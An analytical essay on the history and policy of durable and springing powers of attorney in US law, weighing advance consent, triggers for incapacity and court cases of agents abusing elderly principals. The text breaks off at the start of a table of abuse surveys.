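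However, the limit was a crude measure of risk. A person who loses all of a $50,000 estate is usually worse off than one who loses $50,000 out of $1 million. If the safeguards were meant to prevent ruin, people with small estates needed them at least as much as people with large ones. The drafters seem to have accepted lighter protection for people with small estates because those people could not afford anything better.

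Only five states adopted the Model Act, and all but Arkansas had repealed it by 1985. North Dakota set no limits on property or income. Boxx found that the other four states' limits ranged from $3,000 to $60,000 in property and from $2,400 to $10,000 in yearly income. Whitton found Arkansas's limits still in force in 2007, at $20,000 in property (not counting the home) and $6,000 in income. But according to Boxx, Arkansas had also adopted provisions like those of the Uniform Probate Code, so residents could apparently make a durable power without going before a judge.

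### The short statutes of 1969 and 1979

NCCUSL's Uniform Probate Code, a model statute on wills, estates and guardianship, appeared in 1969. It followed Virginia's approach rather than the 1964 model, and so left out the judge's approval, the filing, the limit on property and the judge's power to order accounts. *Preventing Exploitation and Preserving Autonomy* (Craft, 2015) quotes the words that made a power durable under section 5-501: "This power of attorney shall not be affected by disability of the principal". Similar words were also enough. The same section let a principal create a springing power, under which the agent's authority began only when the principal became disabled.

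The official comments do not explain this choice. Boxx points out that a separate committee had been working on the Code since 1962, which may be why the Code never refers to the Model Act. The committee also wanted, more broadly, to reduce the need for guardianship and simplify the proceedings that remained, so it probably would not have wanted to require everyone who signed a power of attorney to go before a judge.

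The State Bar of California liked the idea of a durable power but in 1973 suggested involving a notary or witnesses, to impress on the principal how much authority she was giving away. A witness can make the principal stop and think before she signs, but does not supervise what the agent does later, such as selling her house.

The drafters of 1964 would have expected extensive safeguards to replace the limit on estate size. The Code dropped the limit, and the only safeguards it supplied were a guardian's rights to accounts and to revoke the power. The 1964 warning was a prediction, and in 1969 there was little experience to test it against. But as far as Boxx's account shows, the Code's drafters never discussed it.

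In 1979 NCCUSL reissued the provisions as the Uniform Durable Power of Attorney Act, which a state could adopt without the rest of the Code. The Act had five short sections. It still required express words, but added "incapacity" to "disability". Craft reports that its drafters wanted to give people of modest means a simple way to do what wealthier people did with trusts. A 1987 amendment made it irrelevant how long ago the principal had signed.

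Durable powers spread quickly. In 1972, according to Boxx, a panel of estate-planning experts discussed powers of attorney without mentioning durable ones. Thirty-three states had authorized them by 1977 and 42 by 1981. The last of the fifty states did so in 1983, according to one of Boxx's sources, or in 1984, according to Craft. The District of Columbia followed in 1987.

### Durability by default

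Section 104 of the 2006 Act reversed the presumption, so a power that does not mention incapacity is now durable. NCCUSL says it based the rule on the assumption that most principals want durability "as a hedge against the need for guardianship".

| Text | What makes a power durable | Formalities | Limit on property or income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Act (1954) | Words showing that intention | A written document | None |
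| Model Act (1964) | Following the Act's procedure | A judge's approval and public filing | Yes, at an amount each state chooses |
| Uniform Probate Code (1969) | Words showing that intention | A written document | None |
| Uniform Durable Power of Attorney Act (1979) | Words showing that intention | A written document | None |
| Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006) | Nothing further, unless the document says that incapacity ends it | A signature; notarization is optional but makes others readier to accept it | None |

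The assumption is plausible, since many people sign a power of attorney with old age in mind, but NCCUSL's published evidence for it is thin. Before drafting the Act, NCCUSL surveyed lawyers with experience in estates and elder law and received 371 replies. The Act's prefatory note lists eleven points on which more than 70% of respondents agreed, including remedies for abuse and express authority for gifts, but durability by default is not among them.

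Hook and Johnson (2009), in *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, call section 104 "a major change" but advise lawyers to keep stating in the document that it survives incapacity. One reason to do so is that some states still require an express statement. Under section 107 of the 2006 Act, if a power doesn't say which state's law applies, its meaning depends on the law of the place where the principal signed it. Two sisters could therefore sign identical powers without that statement, one in a state with the 2006 Act and the other in a state that requires it. If both had strokes, only the first sister's agent could go on paying her bills.

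As more states adopt the 2006 Act, a power of attorney that doesn't say whether it is durable is treated as durable in more places. In 2009, Hook and Johnson counted five states with the Act, and in January 2015 Craft counted 17. By 2019 there were 26, and the National Notary Association reports that the District of Columbia has adopted it as well.

### The argument from advance consent

The case for letting an agent continue after the principal's incapacity can be set out in four premises:

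1. A capable person may make arrangements that bind her later, when she is no longer capable.
2. This principal foresaw that she might become incapacitated and meant the power for that situation.
3. She chose this agent for the job.
4. The alternative, usually a guardianship or nobody at all, would be worse for her.

If all four are true, ending the agent's authority when the principal loses capacity defeats her plan and leaves her worse off. Martina at 74 fits them well. She has watched friends decline, trusts Juan, has asked a lawyer for a durable power and wants to keep her family out of court. It would be hard to justify telling her that the law will cancel the arrangement, for her protection, just when she meant it to be used.

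The first premise is the least controversial. People often bind themselves with leases and loans, and a trust can continue after the person who set it up has lost capacity. But the terms of a lease are fixed, while a general power leaves most decisions to the agent. Martina is also unusual among people who bind themselves because she can revoke the power whenever she likes until she loses capacity, so it binds her only once she can no longer object. The argument therefore depends heavily on the other three premises, which do not hold for every principal.

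### When her wealth or her wishes change

Suppose Martina owned her house and $40,000 in savings when she signed. Two years after she loses capacity, her brother dies and leaves her $900,000. If she used the statutory form in the 2006 Act and initialled the line for all general subjects, Juan can collect the inheritance and invest it. A Delaware judge could once have ended the power because her estate had grown too large for it. Under the later statutes, neither the size of the estate nor the age of the document affects Juan's authority.

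Martina foresaw her incapacity but not this change in her wealth. She picked Juan to pay bills from a small account, and doing that well is weak evidence that he can manage a large portfolio or resist the temptation to borrow from it. The fourth premise also becomes less certain. A guardianship that would have used up much of her savings would take a far smaller share of $940,000, and a family might reasonably think court supervision worth the money. If the brother had died while she was still well, she could have revised the power, and leaving it unchanged would have been some evidence of what she wanted.

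Changes in her wishes raise a different problem. The 2006 Act requires the agent to do what he knows the principal reasonably expects or, if he does not know, to act in her best interest. This gives Juan some room to follow her when she starts to prefer a different nursing home or wants to spend more on her garden, but it helps much less if she no longer wants him as her agent.

Suppose Martina, who no longer has the capacity to revoke the power, tells a nurse that her son Juan is robbing her and that she wants her niece to take over. Her objection does not end his authority. Defenders of durability can reply that she agreed to this arrangement while she had capacity, and that her illness may be causing the complaint. A federal appeals court observed in 1996, in a line that Craft quotes, that "paranoid suspicions are a common incident of dementia". But a principal might make the same accusation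 against an honest agent as against a thieving one. The argument from consent gives a reason to prefer Martina's earlier judgement of Juan to her later one, but no way to find out whether he has changed.

The 2006 Act covers one situation in which the principal's wishes are likely to have changed. If the agent is the principal's spouse, the agent's authority ends when either of them files for divorce, unless the document provides otherwise. Most people going through a divorce would presumably want that, including those who have forgotten about the power. The Act has no similar rule for a son who is estranged from his mother, perhaps because no court filing marks the date of an estrangement.

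### When the principal did not know

The harder case is a principal who never thought about incapacity. Daniel, for example, is 58 and about to leave for a year's work overseas. He finds the statutory form online, initials every general subject and names a neighbour as his agent, mainly because the neighbour is close enough to deal with tenants and repairs. He sets no end date, and when he comes home he forgets about the form. Eleven years later he has a severe stroke. In a state with the 2006 Act, the neighbour may still have authority over everything he owns.

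Daniel would have been safer if he had authorized a single sale, because a power ends once the agent has accomplished its purpose. He did have some warning. The form's opening notice states that the agent can act "whether or not you are able to act for yourself" and that the authority generally lasts until death or revocation. A careful reader would work out that this includes dementia or a coma, but someone packing for a year abroad might well take it to mean that the neighbour can act while he is away. The form does not use the word "durable" and has no line for choosing or refusing durability. NCCUSL acknowledges in its comment that the form has no express prompts for departing from the durability default or several others.

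For Daniel, the first premise is still true, but it shows only that he could have bound himself. The second is false. The third is true only in a limited sense, since he chose the neighbour to look after a house for a year. Only the fourth could justify the neighbour's continued authority, and it depends on whether the neighbour is honest. An honest neighbour would spare Daniel's family a court case, but if the neighbour is dishonest, a guardian might have been much better.

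Older statutes did not guarantee understanding either. A principal could sign a form containing the Virginia sentence without reading it, although the sentence at least mentioned disability and somebody had to decide to include it. Only the Model Act required anyone to check that the principal understood, and it gave that task to a judge. Craft's criticism of the 2006 Act's defaults largely concerns people like Daniel, who fill in a form without a lawyer. He proposes that the agent's authority begin only at incapacity by default. Under that rule, the neighbour could not have managed the house during Daniel's year abroad unless Daniel had chosen otherwise.

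The argument for section 104 is that legislators have to make some rule for people who do not say whether they want durability, and either rule will be wrong for some of them. After a stroke, a principal cannot correct the result, whether by adding the words required for durability or by striking durability out. If far more of these people want durability than do not, it may well be the better default, at least where most agents are honest. But this argument, as NCCUSL presents it, is about what most people would have wanted, and it does not show that Daniel agreed.

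The drafters could also have dealt with the uncertainty less drastically, by keeping durability as the default and adding a line to the form for principals to initial if they did not want it. Daniel might then have noticed the question. The form already makes the principal initial separate lines before the agent can make gifts or change who inherits her life insurance, so that she does not grant these powers by accident. Requiring initials to make the power durable would have left some people who overlooked the line with a power that lapsed when they needed it, which is the failure that section 104 avoids.

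### What consent leaves out

The statutes deal fairly easily with the capacity and will arguments from *Davis v. Lane*. The Virginia Act resolves the capacity argument by making the agent's acts bind the principal as though she were well. On the will argument, a principal who knowingly signs a durable power has expressed her will in advance, though this reasoning is less convincing for someone like Daniel.

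Advance consent also answers part of the supervision argument. If the principal has signed a statement that the authority should continue, no one has to infer anything from her silence, the way Parker did. When she signed, Martina also accepted the risk that she would one day be unable to revoke the power.

But Parker began from the principal's right to watch over the agent, and Martina's consent does not put anyone else in a position to do so. Suppose Juan pays a friend $900 for a gutter repair worth $300. Before she lost capacity, Martina would have questioned the payment when the statement arrived. Her durable power still allows Juan to write the cheque, but it doesn't give anyone the job of reading the statement.

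Whitton thinks that any arrangement for managing an incapacitated person's property should make up for the person's lost ability to monitor, get the necessary tasks done, and reach decisions that fit the person's values as far as the manager knows them. A durable power works very well for getting the tasks done. It often works well for reaching decisions that fit the principal's values, because the agent is usually somebody who knows her. To make up for her lost ability to monitor, it relies mainly on her having chosen an honest agent and on the duties that the law imposes on him.

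The guardian clause was the only provision in the Virginia Act that let someone else take over supervising the agent, and the Uniform Probate Code copied it. A family that wants a guardian has to go through the court proceeding that the durable power was meant to spare them. In practice, then, a guardian is appointed only if the durable power has already failed in its main purpose, or if somebody suspects that it has.

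Better drafting alone could not have solved this problem. Boxx, in a passage that Whitton quotes, argues that thorough monitoring would "essentially gut the usefulness" of a power of attorney, because the cost and intrusion would effectively turn it into a guardianship. The 1964 drafters saw the same conflict and tried to avoid it by limiting these powers to small estates. Later statutes kept the low cost but dropped the limit, which left the amount of supervision to be settled afterwards. Legislators are still adjusting it. In 2026 both houses of the Virginia General Assembly passed *An Act to amend and reenact § 64.2-1612* (2026), a bill to revise what an agent must disclose about his work.

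## Springing powers, which begin at incapacity

Under the durable power that Martina signed, Juan could write cheques on her account from the first day, years before she needed help. She was content with that, but many people would rather not give anyone else access to their money while they can still manage it themselves. A springing power delays the agent's authority, usually until the principal loses capacity.

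At a course for lawyers in 1988, several solicitors described clients who wanted an "enduring" power, British Columbia's term for a durable one, but asked for a way to delay its effect. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia's *Report on the Enduring Power of Attorney* (1990) compares such people to someone making a will. An executor has no power until the testator dies, and nobody takes the delay as a sign of distrust, because the executor has nothing to do before then.

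### The second form of words

The Uniform Probate Code of 1969 contained an alternative to the wording that kept an existing power in effect through disability: "This power of attorney shall become effective upon the disability of the principal". According to Craft, no earlier state law or uniform act had allowed springing powers.

The sentence gave no way to tell when the power had taken effect. If Juan takes a document containing it to the bank, the cashier cannot tell from the document whether Martina is disabled, and Juan has no authority unless she is. A court order would settle the question, but the family wanted the document to avoid going to court.

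By 1979, critics of the Code had raised this problem of proof, and there was also some doubt about whether springing powers were valid at all. The Uniform Durable Power of Attorney Act's drafters addressed both points in their official comment, as Craft recounts. They confirmed that a principal could postpone her agent's authority. They also said that lawyers could choose their own words to describe when the authority would begin, and they suggested some ways to establish incapacity, but the text of the Act still contained no test for it.

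A careful lawyer could therefore write a clause requiring, say, a letter from Martina's doctor. But the Act did not make the letter conclusive, so a cautious bank might still want to know whether the doctor was right. The New York Law Revision Commission, in a passage that the Law Reform Commission of British Columbia quotes, thought that the lack of guidance discouraged people from using springing powers. It counted only 17 states that had adopted the springing language. It also suggested that legislators may have left out guidance because they wanted each principal to choose the trigger and the proof.

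### Holding the document back

There is a cruder way to get a similar result. Martina signs a durable power that takes effect at once, but she gives the paper to her lawyer or a friend, who is to hand it to Juan when she can no longer cope. This works because most outsiders will not deal with an agent who cannot produce his authority. (The woman in *Fischer v. Gorman* made a similar arrangement when she told her maid when to deliver the deeds.)

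The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia points out that this is not a true springing power. Juan has legal authority from the day his mother signs, and lacks only the means to prove it. The person holding the document has to judge Martina's mental state and may be liable if he gets it wrong. Clear written instructions help, such as an instruction to release the document on receiving affidavits from two doctors. The safeguard has probably become weaker since 1990. Under section 106 of the 2006 Act, a photocopy or an electronically transmitted copy generally has the same effect as the original, so Juan may need only a scan.

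Some principals don't tell the agent that the document exists. Whitton objects to these secret powers because the agent may be unwilling to serve or may not know what the principal would want. Craft instead infers that people who hide the document probably did not want to grant immediate authority. This seems right, since a principal who hides the document gets no help from the agent while she is well and learns nothing about how he would use the power.

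### New York's statute

In 1988 New York enacted its Law Revision Commission's solution, under which the principal chose in advance who would judge whether the event had happened. A power could begin on a fixed date or on a contingency. If it began on a contingency, the document had to require one or more named people to declare in writing that the contingency had occurred. The power took effect when they made that declaration, "without regard to whether the specified contingency has occurred".

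Under this rule, a bank needed the document and a declaration signed by the right person, and did not have to judge the principal's mental state. The principal could also name one person to make the declaration and another to be the agent. If Martina had a friend who would quickly notice that she was failing but who was bad with money, she could name the friend to make the declaration and Juan to be the agent. The triggering event did not have to be an illness. The New York commissioners gave the example of a woman who regularly worked in a place where terrorism was common and wanted an agent to take over if someone took her hostage.

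The drawback of this certainty is that a mistaken declaration has the same effect as a correct one. If Martina's friend mistakes a bad week for incapacity and makes the declaration, the bank can safely deal with Juan while Martina is still capable. The risk of error moves from the bank to the principal, who at least chose the person making the declaration.

The New York proposal did not bar the agent from being that person, and the Law Reform Commission of British Columbia, which recommended a similar law, expressly allowed it. An agent who can start his own authority by signing a statement has something close to an immediate power. The main difference is that he must sign a claim about the principal's condition, which somebody may later prove false.

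### Section 109, step by step

More than 70% of the lawyers who answered NCCUSL's survey thought that a statute should provide for confirmation that a power of this kind had come into effect. Section 109 of the 2006 Act does this, with a fallback that New York's statute lacked. For Martina and Juan it would work as follows:

1. Martina signs. Unless her document provides for a later date or event, Juan's authority begins immediately. If she is using the statutory form, she has to write the springing clause herself, in a space for special instructions.
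2. She may name one or more people to determine, in writing, that the event has happened. She may name Juan.
3. If she has named nobody, or if the person she named is unable or unwilling to decide, a physician or licensed psychologist can determine in writing that she is incapacitated. If the reason is that she is missing, in detention or stranded abroad, the determination comes from a lawyer, a judge or a suitable government official.
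4. Anyone she named to determine her incapacity may obtain her medical information and talk to her doctors. Section 109 gives that person the status of her "personal representative" under HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health records. This does not include any power to make medical decisions for her.

The fallback in step 3 helps if Martina's friend has died or does not want to be involved, but apparently not if the friend visits her and concludes that she can still manage. NCCUSL explains in its comment that the fallback is available only when nobody has made a determination, and that families cannot use it to challenge the decision of the person the principal chose. If Juan thinks the friend is wrong, he will probably have to go to court.

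Step 4 is also limited to people whom the principal named to decide whether she is incapacitated. If Martina named nobody, section 109 gives Juan no right to see her records while he looks for a doctor who will write the determination. If she did name somebody, that person can apparently see her records before she is found incapacitated, because he needs them to make that decision. A principal who chose a springing power for privacy may therefore have given another person access to her medical records while she was still well.

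### The doctor's letter that nobody produced

*Marcy Doolin v. David L. Owen* (McNeill, 2025), a Kentucky Court of Appeals opinion, concerns a power of attorney whose trigger had not been met. In 2015 Linda Miller signed a power of attorney that would take effect "only upon my disability as confirmed by my personal physician in writing". On 6 December 2017 her agent, Kang, used it to create a trust with Marcy Doolin as the beneficiary. The next day a court entered a judgment that Miller was disabled, having found her wholly unable to manage her finances. After Miller died in 2022, Doolin asked a court to uphold the trust. Miller's brother, who was administering the estate, opposed her.

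The trial judge accepted that Miller had been disabled when Kang acted. Other physicians had said so, and Doolin later produced a brain scan report from that September and a report by a doctor who had assessed Miller for the disability case. But the record contained no written confirmation from Miller's personal physician, Francis Weinstock. Doolin filed seven pages of Weinstock's records on the eve of a hearing, but they did not contain one either. The appeal court treated the clause as an ordinary contract term. Because nobody had met the condition, the power had never come into force, and the trust was void from the beginning.

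Greenleaf Trust's *Agents Amending Trusts*, a trust company's newsletter, presents the Kentucky decision as an example of the dangers of springing powers, or at least of conditions so narrow that they become impossible to meet. The opinion does not show that the condition in this case was impossible to meet. Weinstock may have refused to confirm the disability, or perhaps nobody asked. Section 109 would have allowed another physician to confirm it if Weinstock had been unable or unwilling, but not if Kang had simply failed to ask.

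It is also unclear whether the strict reading harmed Miller. Doolin argued that the trust reflected Miller's intentions, but the courts decided the case without resolving this. If Doolin was right, the strict reading defeated Miller's wishes because a letter was missing. If not, the condition stopped an unauthorized agent from committing her property to a trust one day before a court found her disabled, which is the kind of protection people want from a strict trigger.

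### Whether springing should be the default

NCCUSL made immediate effect the default because it reasoned that an agent who can be trusted under a springing power should be trustworthy enough to hold an immediate one. The argument has some force, because a dishonest agent can do the most damage once the principal can no longer supervise. If Martina is afraid to trust Juan with her accounts while she can read the statements, it's hard to see why she should trust him with them once she can't. Whitton advises someone in that position to reconsider her choice of agent.

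In NCCUSL's survey, 61% of the lawyers said their clients preferred immediate powers, 23% said their clients preferred springing powers and 16% saw no trend. But 89% of the lawyers thought the law should allow springing powers. The figures on client preferences are lawyers' impressions of people who had paid for advice, and Craft notes that a survey of the general public is still needed.

Besides making springing powers the default, Craft would redesign the statutory form to offer a real choice between immediate and springing powers. The present form describes the power as "effective immediately", which he thinks a lay reader could easily take to mean only that the document is valid once she signs it. She may not realize that her agent could use the power at the bank that afternoon. Even if she does, the form has no suggested wording for a springing clause.

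Craft's simplest argument is that many principals never lose capacity, and an agent whose authority never begins cannot misuse it. He cites a survey in which 57% of the reported incidents of abuse took place while the principal was competent or before a court had found the principal incompetent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 57% could include abuse of people with severe dementia whose families never went to court.

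Even when the principal does lose capacity, the delay shortens the time in which an agent can steal. Craft retells another writer's story, based on real events, of a woman given the name Gladys Smith. In 1998, before a serious operation, she appointed her family's accountant under a power that would begin if she became incapacitated. She recovered, and the power did not begin until 2004. Prosecutors later charged the accountant with stealing about $248,000 from her accounts and trust. Her care at home cost about $100,000 a year, so Craft thinks an earlier theft might have forced her to leave sooner. That may be right, but she was capable of reading her statements during those six years, so if the power had begun immediately, she might have caught the accountant stealing and dismissed him.

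Craft also values the involvement of outsiders. A bank that receives a springing power should ask whether the principal is incapacitated, and will typically want a doctor's written confirmation. An agent with bad intentions may then give up, or the doctor may find that the principal still has capacity. However, the 2006 Act allows a bank to rely on the agent's own certification, under penalty of perjury, that the principal is incapacitated. A busy bank may accept this and never see a doctor's letter.

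Craft's last argument is about autonomy. The law presumes that adults are sane until someone proves otherwise, and he thinks the default should likewise presume that a principal will keep managing her own affairs. Martina keeps her rights under an immediate power, but Juan can act without asking her. Craft expects that more people would sign a power of attorney if the agent's authority began only at incapacity, and so fewer would need a guardian.

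### Delay, doctors and banks

Lawyers who prefer immediate powers worry that a springing power may not be usable when the family needs it. Suppose Martina breaks her hip and spends six weeks in hospital with a clear mind. Juan can pay her bills under an immediate power but not under a springing one, because she is not incapacitated. If she has a stroke instead, he must find someone authorized to determine that she is incapacitated and get that determination in writing before he can use the springing power. Her bills may fall due before then.

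The doctors may also disagree. Because capacity can fluctuate, a doctor who sees Martina at ten in the morning may find her capable, while one who sees her at five may not. If the family cannot resolve the disagreement, they may end up in court after all. Even with a valid determination, Juan has to persuade the bank. In 1990 the Law Reform Commission of British Columbia warned that there might be no way to make an outsider deal with an agent whose authority the outsider doubted. The 2006 Act penalizes some refusals, but suing a bank takes time, and Martina's bills may come due before the case ends.

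Craft replies that good drafting can prevent much of this, and that a court can decide the remaining cases. He adds that medical powers of attorney already work this way, since an agent can make medical decisions only once the patient lacks capacity. The comparison only partly supports him, because in a hospital the doctor who assesses the patient is usually involved in the treatment that needs a decision. But Juan has to convince a bank, an insurer and perhaps a buyer for the house, none of whom has met the doctor.

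Florida's legislature sided with the planners. Under the Florida Power of Attorney Act, a power signed on or after 1 October 2011 is generally ineffective if it is set to begin at a future date or event, although springing powers signed earlier can still take effect. A Floridian who wants to delay her agent's authority can sign an immediate power and ask somebody to hold the document, with the drawbacks of that method.

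### A trigger set too early or too late

The harder problem is that a slow decline has no obvious point at which the trigger ought to operate. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia quotes an English lawyers' group, the Holborn Law Society, which wrote that many old people deteriorate "slowly and imperceptibly" and that there is no given moment when they cross the line. Suppose that Martina had signed a springing power, and that her decline went like this:

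| Months since the first signs | What Martina can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Follows her statements, but sometimes forgets a bill |
| 12 | Makes sensible decisions if someone goes through the statement with her |
| 24 | Cannot follow a statement, even with help |
| 36 | No longer remembers that she owns her house |

Assume that month 24 is the right time for Juan to take over, though reasonable people might choose a point several months either side.

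In one version, an infection leaves Martina badly confused in month 6, and her friend signs the determination. She recovers a week later, but Juan's authority has begun, and nothing in the 2006 Act ends it when the principal recovers. Juan, who is honest and worried, accepts an offer of $300,000 for the house, where she had meant to stay for years. Martina can still manage her own accounts and revoke the power. But a bank that has seen the determination has reason to doubt that she can revoke anything, so she may have to prove her capacity to get rid of an agent she does not yet need. Because the power took effect early, she has lost the house and some control over her affairs, and a dishonest agent would have had 18 extra months in which to steal.

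In the other version, Martina's doctor sees her only on good mornings and does not sign until month 33. For nine months she cannot manage her money, and Juan has no authority to do it for her. She lets the home insurance lapse, and a burst pipe causes $25,000 of damage. A stranger on the phone persuades her to send him $15,000. Juan knows something is wrong, but the bank will not discuss her account with him. He could ask a court to appoint a guardian. If he signs for her anyway, his acts may be as ineffective as Kang's.

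Martina can make one of these errors less likely only by making the other more likely. If she requires letters from two doctors, Juan will rarely take over too soon but will often have to wait too long. If she lets him certify her incapacity himself, he won't have to wait, but he can start whenever he likes. Starting late is probably the worse mistake if Juan is honest, because he would have prevented most of the losses, but starting early is worse if he is dishonest. Martina has to choose the test when she signs, before she has seen how he handles her money.

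An immediate durable power avoids the problem because nobody has to decide when Martina lost capacity. It gives Juan authority before she needs him to have it, but she can then watch him work for years. Even if her friend signs too soon under a springing power, she can still read the statements for some months and object to what she finds.

If the trigger works perfectly, Martina gets no such chance. A springing power stops Juan from acting only while she could still check on him herself, so she cannot check even the first cheque he signs. The friend or doctor who certifies her incapacity examines her once and has no duty under section 109 to look at what Juan does next. In Gladys Smith's case, the suspected thefts came to light because a bank employee reported a concern about an overdraft.

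## What goes wrong when the principal can no longer check the agent

A principal supervises her agent through several acts, and dementia takes away her ability to perform some before others. Juan paid $900 for a gutter repair worth $300, and the table lists what Martina could do about it if she were well.

| Act | What Martina does about the gutter | What she needs in order to do it |
|---|---|---|
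| Instructing | Tells Juan beforehand to get two quotes | Knowing what she wants |
| Noticing | Sees $900 on her statement and thinks it is too much | Reading the statement unprompted and remembering what repairs cost |
| Asking for accounts | Asks Juan for the invoice | A doubt about the payment, and the ability to follow his answer |
| Correcting | Tells Juan to get $600 back | Holding to her view while he argues |
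| Approving afterwards | Decides that she can live with the price | Understanding what she approves, though in practice a nod may be enough |
| Revoking | Dismisses Juan and tells the bank | Judging that she is better off without him |
| Suing | Hires a lawyer to recover the money | Evidence, money and months of attention |

Martina probably first loses the ability to notice that something is wrong with the payment, because nobody prompts her to look and she has to compare it with prices and habits she may no longer remember. Once she stops noticing, she has no reason to ask for the invoice, argue with Juan or sue him, even if she could still do some of these things. She is also likely to lose the ability to sue early, because suing takes sustained effort. She can give simple instructions for longer, since someone who can't follow a bank statement may still know that she wants the gas bill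 paid. She may keep the ability to approve things longest, because Juan can put a paper in front of her to sign. This order is an inference from what each act demands, and a particular person's illness may not follow it.

If the order is roughly right, Martina loses the ability to restrain Juan before she loses the ability to help him, so she can still approve bad payments after she has stopped catching them.

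The principal can revoke the power of attorney with one sentence and a signature, but she needs a reason to do it, and Juan, her agent, may reply that she is too ill to revoke anything. The New York State Law Revision Commission's *Report on Proposed Revisions to the General Obligations Law* (2003) proposed that a signed revocation delivered to the agent should end his authority even if he disputes her capacity.

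### The months when she can still sign

A year after her first symptoms, Martina in the earlier timeline could make sensible decisions if someone went through the statement with her. If that person is Juan, she is checking his work using information he selects. He can describe the $900 as the going rate, and she will sensibly agree.

During these months everyone else still treats the principal as the supervisor. *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest* (Whitton, 2013) explains that the 2006 Act generally requires an agent to disclose his transactions only if a court orders it or someone on a short list asks. While the principal is alive, the list consists of the principal, a guardian or other fiduciary acting for her, and a government agency with authority to protect her welfare. Juan can correctly tell a worried niece, who is not on the list, that her aunt is entitled to see the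 records, but her aunt no longer thinks to ask for them.

Martina can also sign new documents, including a new power of attorney. Frances Perkins, a widow in Cobb County, Georgia, signed one in September 2011, a few days before her 90th birthday and in the early stages of dementia. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the agent was Jeff Carr, a stranger to her a couple of years before. Over the next two years he stole $3.6 million from her and spent some of it on Cadillac Escalades and Rolex watches. Her two daughters were estranged, which may have made it easier for an outsider to take over.

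The agent is sometimes someone the family already knew. Two sisters told the Miami Herald that a family friend had drained much of their aunt's life savings after the aunt signed a power of attorney in October 2022. One of them said their aunt had believed she was choosing someone who would protect her interests.

An agent can also get the principal to sign a document that the agent has no power to sign for her. Craft describes *In re Estate of Cumbee*, a 1999 South Carolina case in which a son used a power of attorney to move money from his mother's joint accounts into accounts in his name alone. His mother also signed a will leaving him everything, although her earlier wills had divided her estate equally among her children. The son needed her signature because an agent generally can't make a will for the principal. The court held that he had obtained the will through undue influence.

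A person should not lose the right to sign as soon as she struggles with a statement. Martina at this stage may know very well whether she wants to sell her house. But her signature still looks like evidence that she is supervising the agent, when she has mostly stopped doing so.

### Virginia Freck's savings

Craft, following Whitton, divides abuse into three kinds. An agent may exceed the authority the document gives him, use his position for his own benefit (self-dealing), or defeat the principal's expectations.

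Virginia Freck's case involved self-dealing on a large scale. Freck had saved carefully all her life. After her husband died she lived alone in Florida, and at some point she began to show signs of dementia. Her husband's great-nephew, Joe, offered to help, and she moved to Alabama, where he had family. In 2006 Joe had her sign a power of attorney that his girlfriend had drafted.

Joe then went through about $53,000 of her money a month. He drank, gambled in casinos and bought, among other things, a bulldozer, motorcycles, a convenience store and a house to live in. He took more than $2.5 million in all, or about four years of spending at that rate. The thefts were discovered only when one of Freck's bank accounts was overdrawn and she was close to eviction from her apartment. In 2012, when Freck was 98, a court entered a civil judgment against Joe. He was also convicted of elder financial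 exploitation.

Freck was in her nineties, and her statements showed spending on a bulldozer, which anyone reading them with ordinary care would have questioned. Craft (2014), in *Preventing Power of Attorney Abuse*, thinks a lawyer might have prevented the theft just by following the profession's ethical rules, which include checking that the client is competent. That is plausible, because a lawyer who found her incompetent might have refused to let her sign. But a lawyer who found her competent would normally have finished his work at the signing, before Joe's spending began.

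An overdraft also exposed the suspected thefts from Gladys Smith, but overdrafts are a poor way to detect theft because they happen when nearly all the money is gone. If Joe had taken $5,000 a month and kept paying the rent, Freck might have died before anyone looked at her accounts.

### George Ferrara's last weeks

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has exceeded his authority, even though anyone can compare what he did with the document, because courts can disagree about what the document allows. In *Matter of Ferrara* (2006), the New York courts took years to agree.

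George Ferrara was a retired stockbroker in Florida with no wife or children. In June 1999 he made a will that left his whole estate to the Salvation Army and expressly left nothing to any relative. He went into the hospital that December, and his nephew Dominick came to help. In January 2000 Dominick brought him to New York. George was malnourished and seriously ill when he entered an assisted living facility there.

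Ten days later Ferrara signed New York's statutory form, naming Dominick and Dominick's father as agents who could act separately. The printed form allowed gifts of up to $10,000 a year each to a spouse, descendants and parents. Ferrara also initialled a typed addition that let the two agents receive gifts "without limitation in amount". A lawyer notarized the form but gave him no advice, and she did not recall anyone using the word "gift".

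Ferrara went back into hospital within days and died on 12 February. In the roughly three weeks after Ferrara signed, Dominick transferred about $820,000 of his uncle's assets to himself. The Salvation Army found out about the will only because a Florida doctor, hoping to collect an unpaid bill, contacted the lawyer who had drafted it.

Dominick testified that his uncle had repeatedly said he wanted Dominick to have everything, and that the only other person who ever heard this was Dominick's wife. The trial judge found that Ferrara had been competent when he signed and that the Salvation Army had not proved the gifts invalid, and a first appeal court agreed. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, reversed. It held that an agent using the statutory form may make gifts only in the principal's best interest, which means gifts that carry out the principal's financial, estate or tax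 plans. The typed addition removed the limit on the amount but left this requirement in place. Dominick had therefore exceeded his authority by giving himself nearly everything his uncle owned, contrary to a will only seven months old.

The court did not need to decide whether Dominick was lying. Ferrara may have changed his mind, as he was dying, about the relatives who came to help him. If so, the rule may have defeated what he wanted, though he could have signed a new will. But the rule also stops an agent from relying on a conversation that nobody outside the agent's household heard, when the principal can't be asked about it. In *Matter of Rosenthal*, an appeal from a January 2023 order, a New York court cited *Ferrara* and repeated the general rule that an agent may not make gifts to himself or others unless the document specifically authorizes them.

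### The pension that went to the wrong people

An agent can stay within the powers the document grants, take nothing for himself and still do the opposite of what the principal wanted. Craft cites Whitton's discussion of Ronald Slomski, whose mother was his agent. She changed the beneficiaries of his pension plan so that the money would go to his siblings instead of the stepdaughters he had raised.

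A bookkeeper might have found every dollar in Slomski's accounts in place. Only someone who knew what he wanted for his stepdaughters could have seen the harm. An outsider can often detect an unauthorized gift by reading the power of attorney, and much self-dealing by reading the bank statements. But the principal may be the only person who knows her own expectations, so abuse that violates them is the hardest kind for anyone else to catch after she loses capacity.

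Many cases belong to more than one kind. In *Levy v. Thompson*, an Ohio case that Craft describes, a woman used a power of attorney to cash in her sister's certificates of deposit. She bought annuities with the money and named herself and her heirs as the beneficiaries. The court held that this was improper. She had benefited herself and also changed who would receive the money when her sister died.

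### How often agents abuse their powers

Between 1993 and 2002, four groups asked professionals about their experience of abuse. Craft reports all four surveys.

| Survey | Who answered | Share who had met or knew of abuse | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
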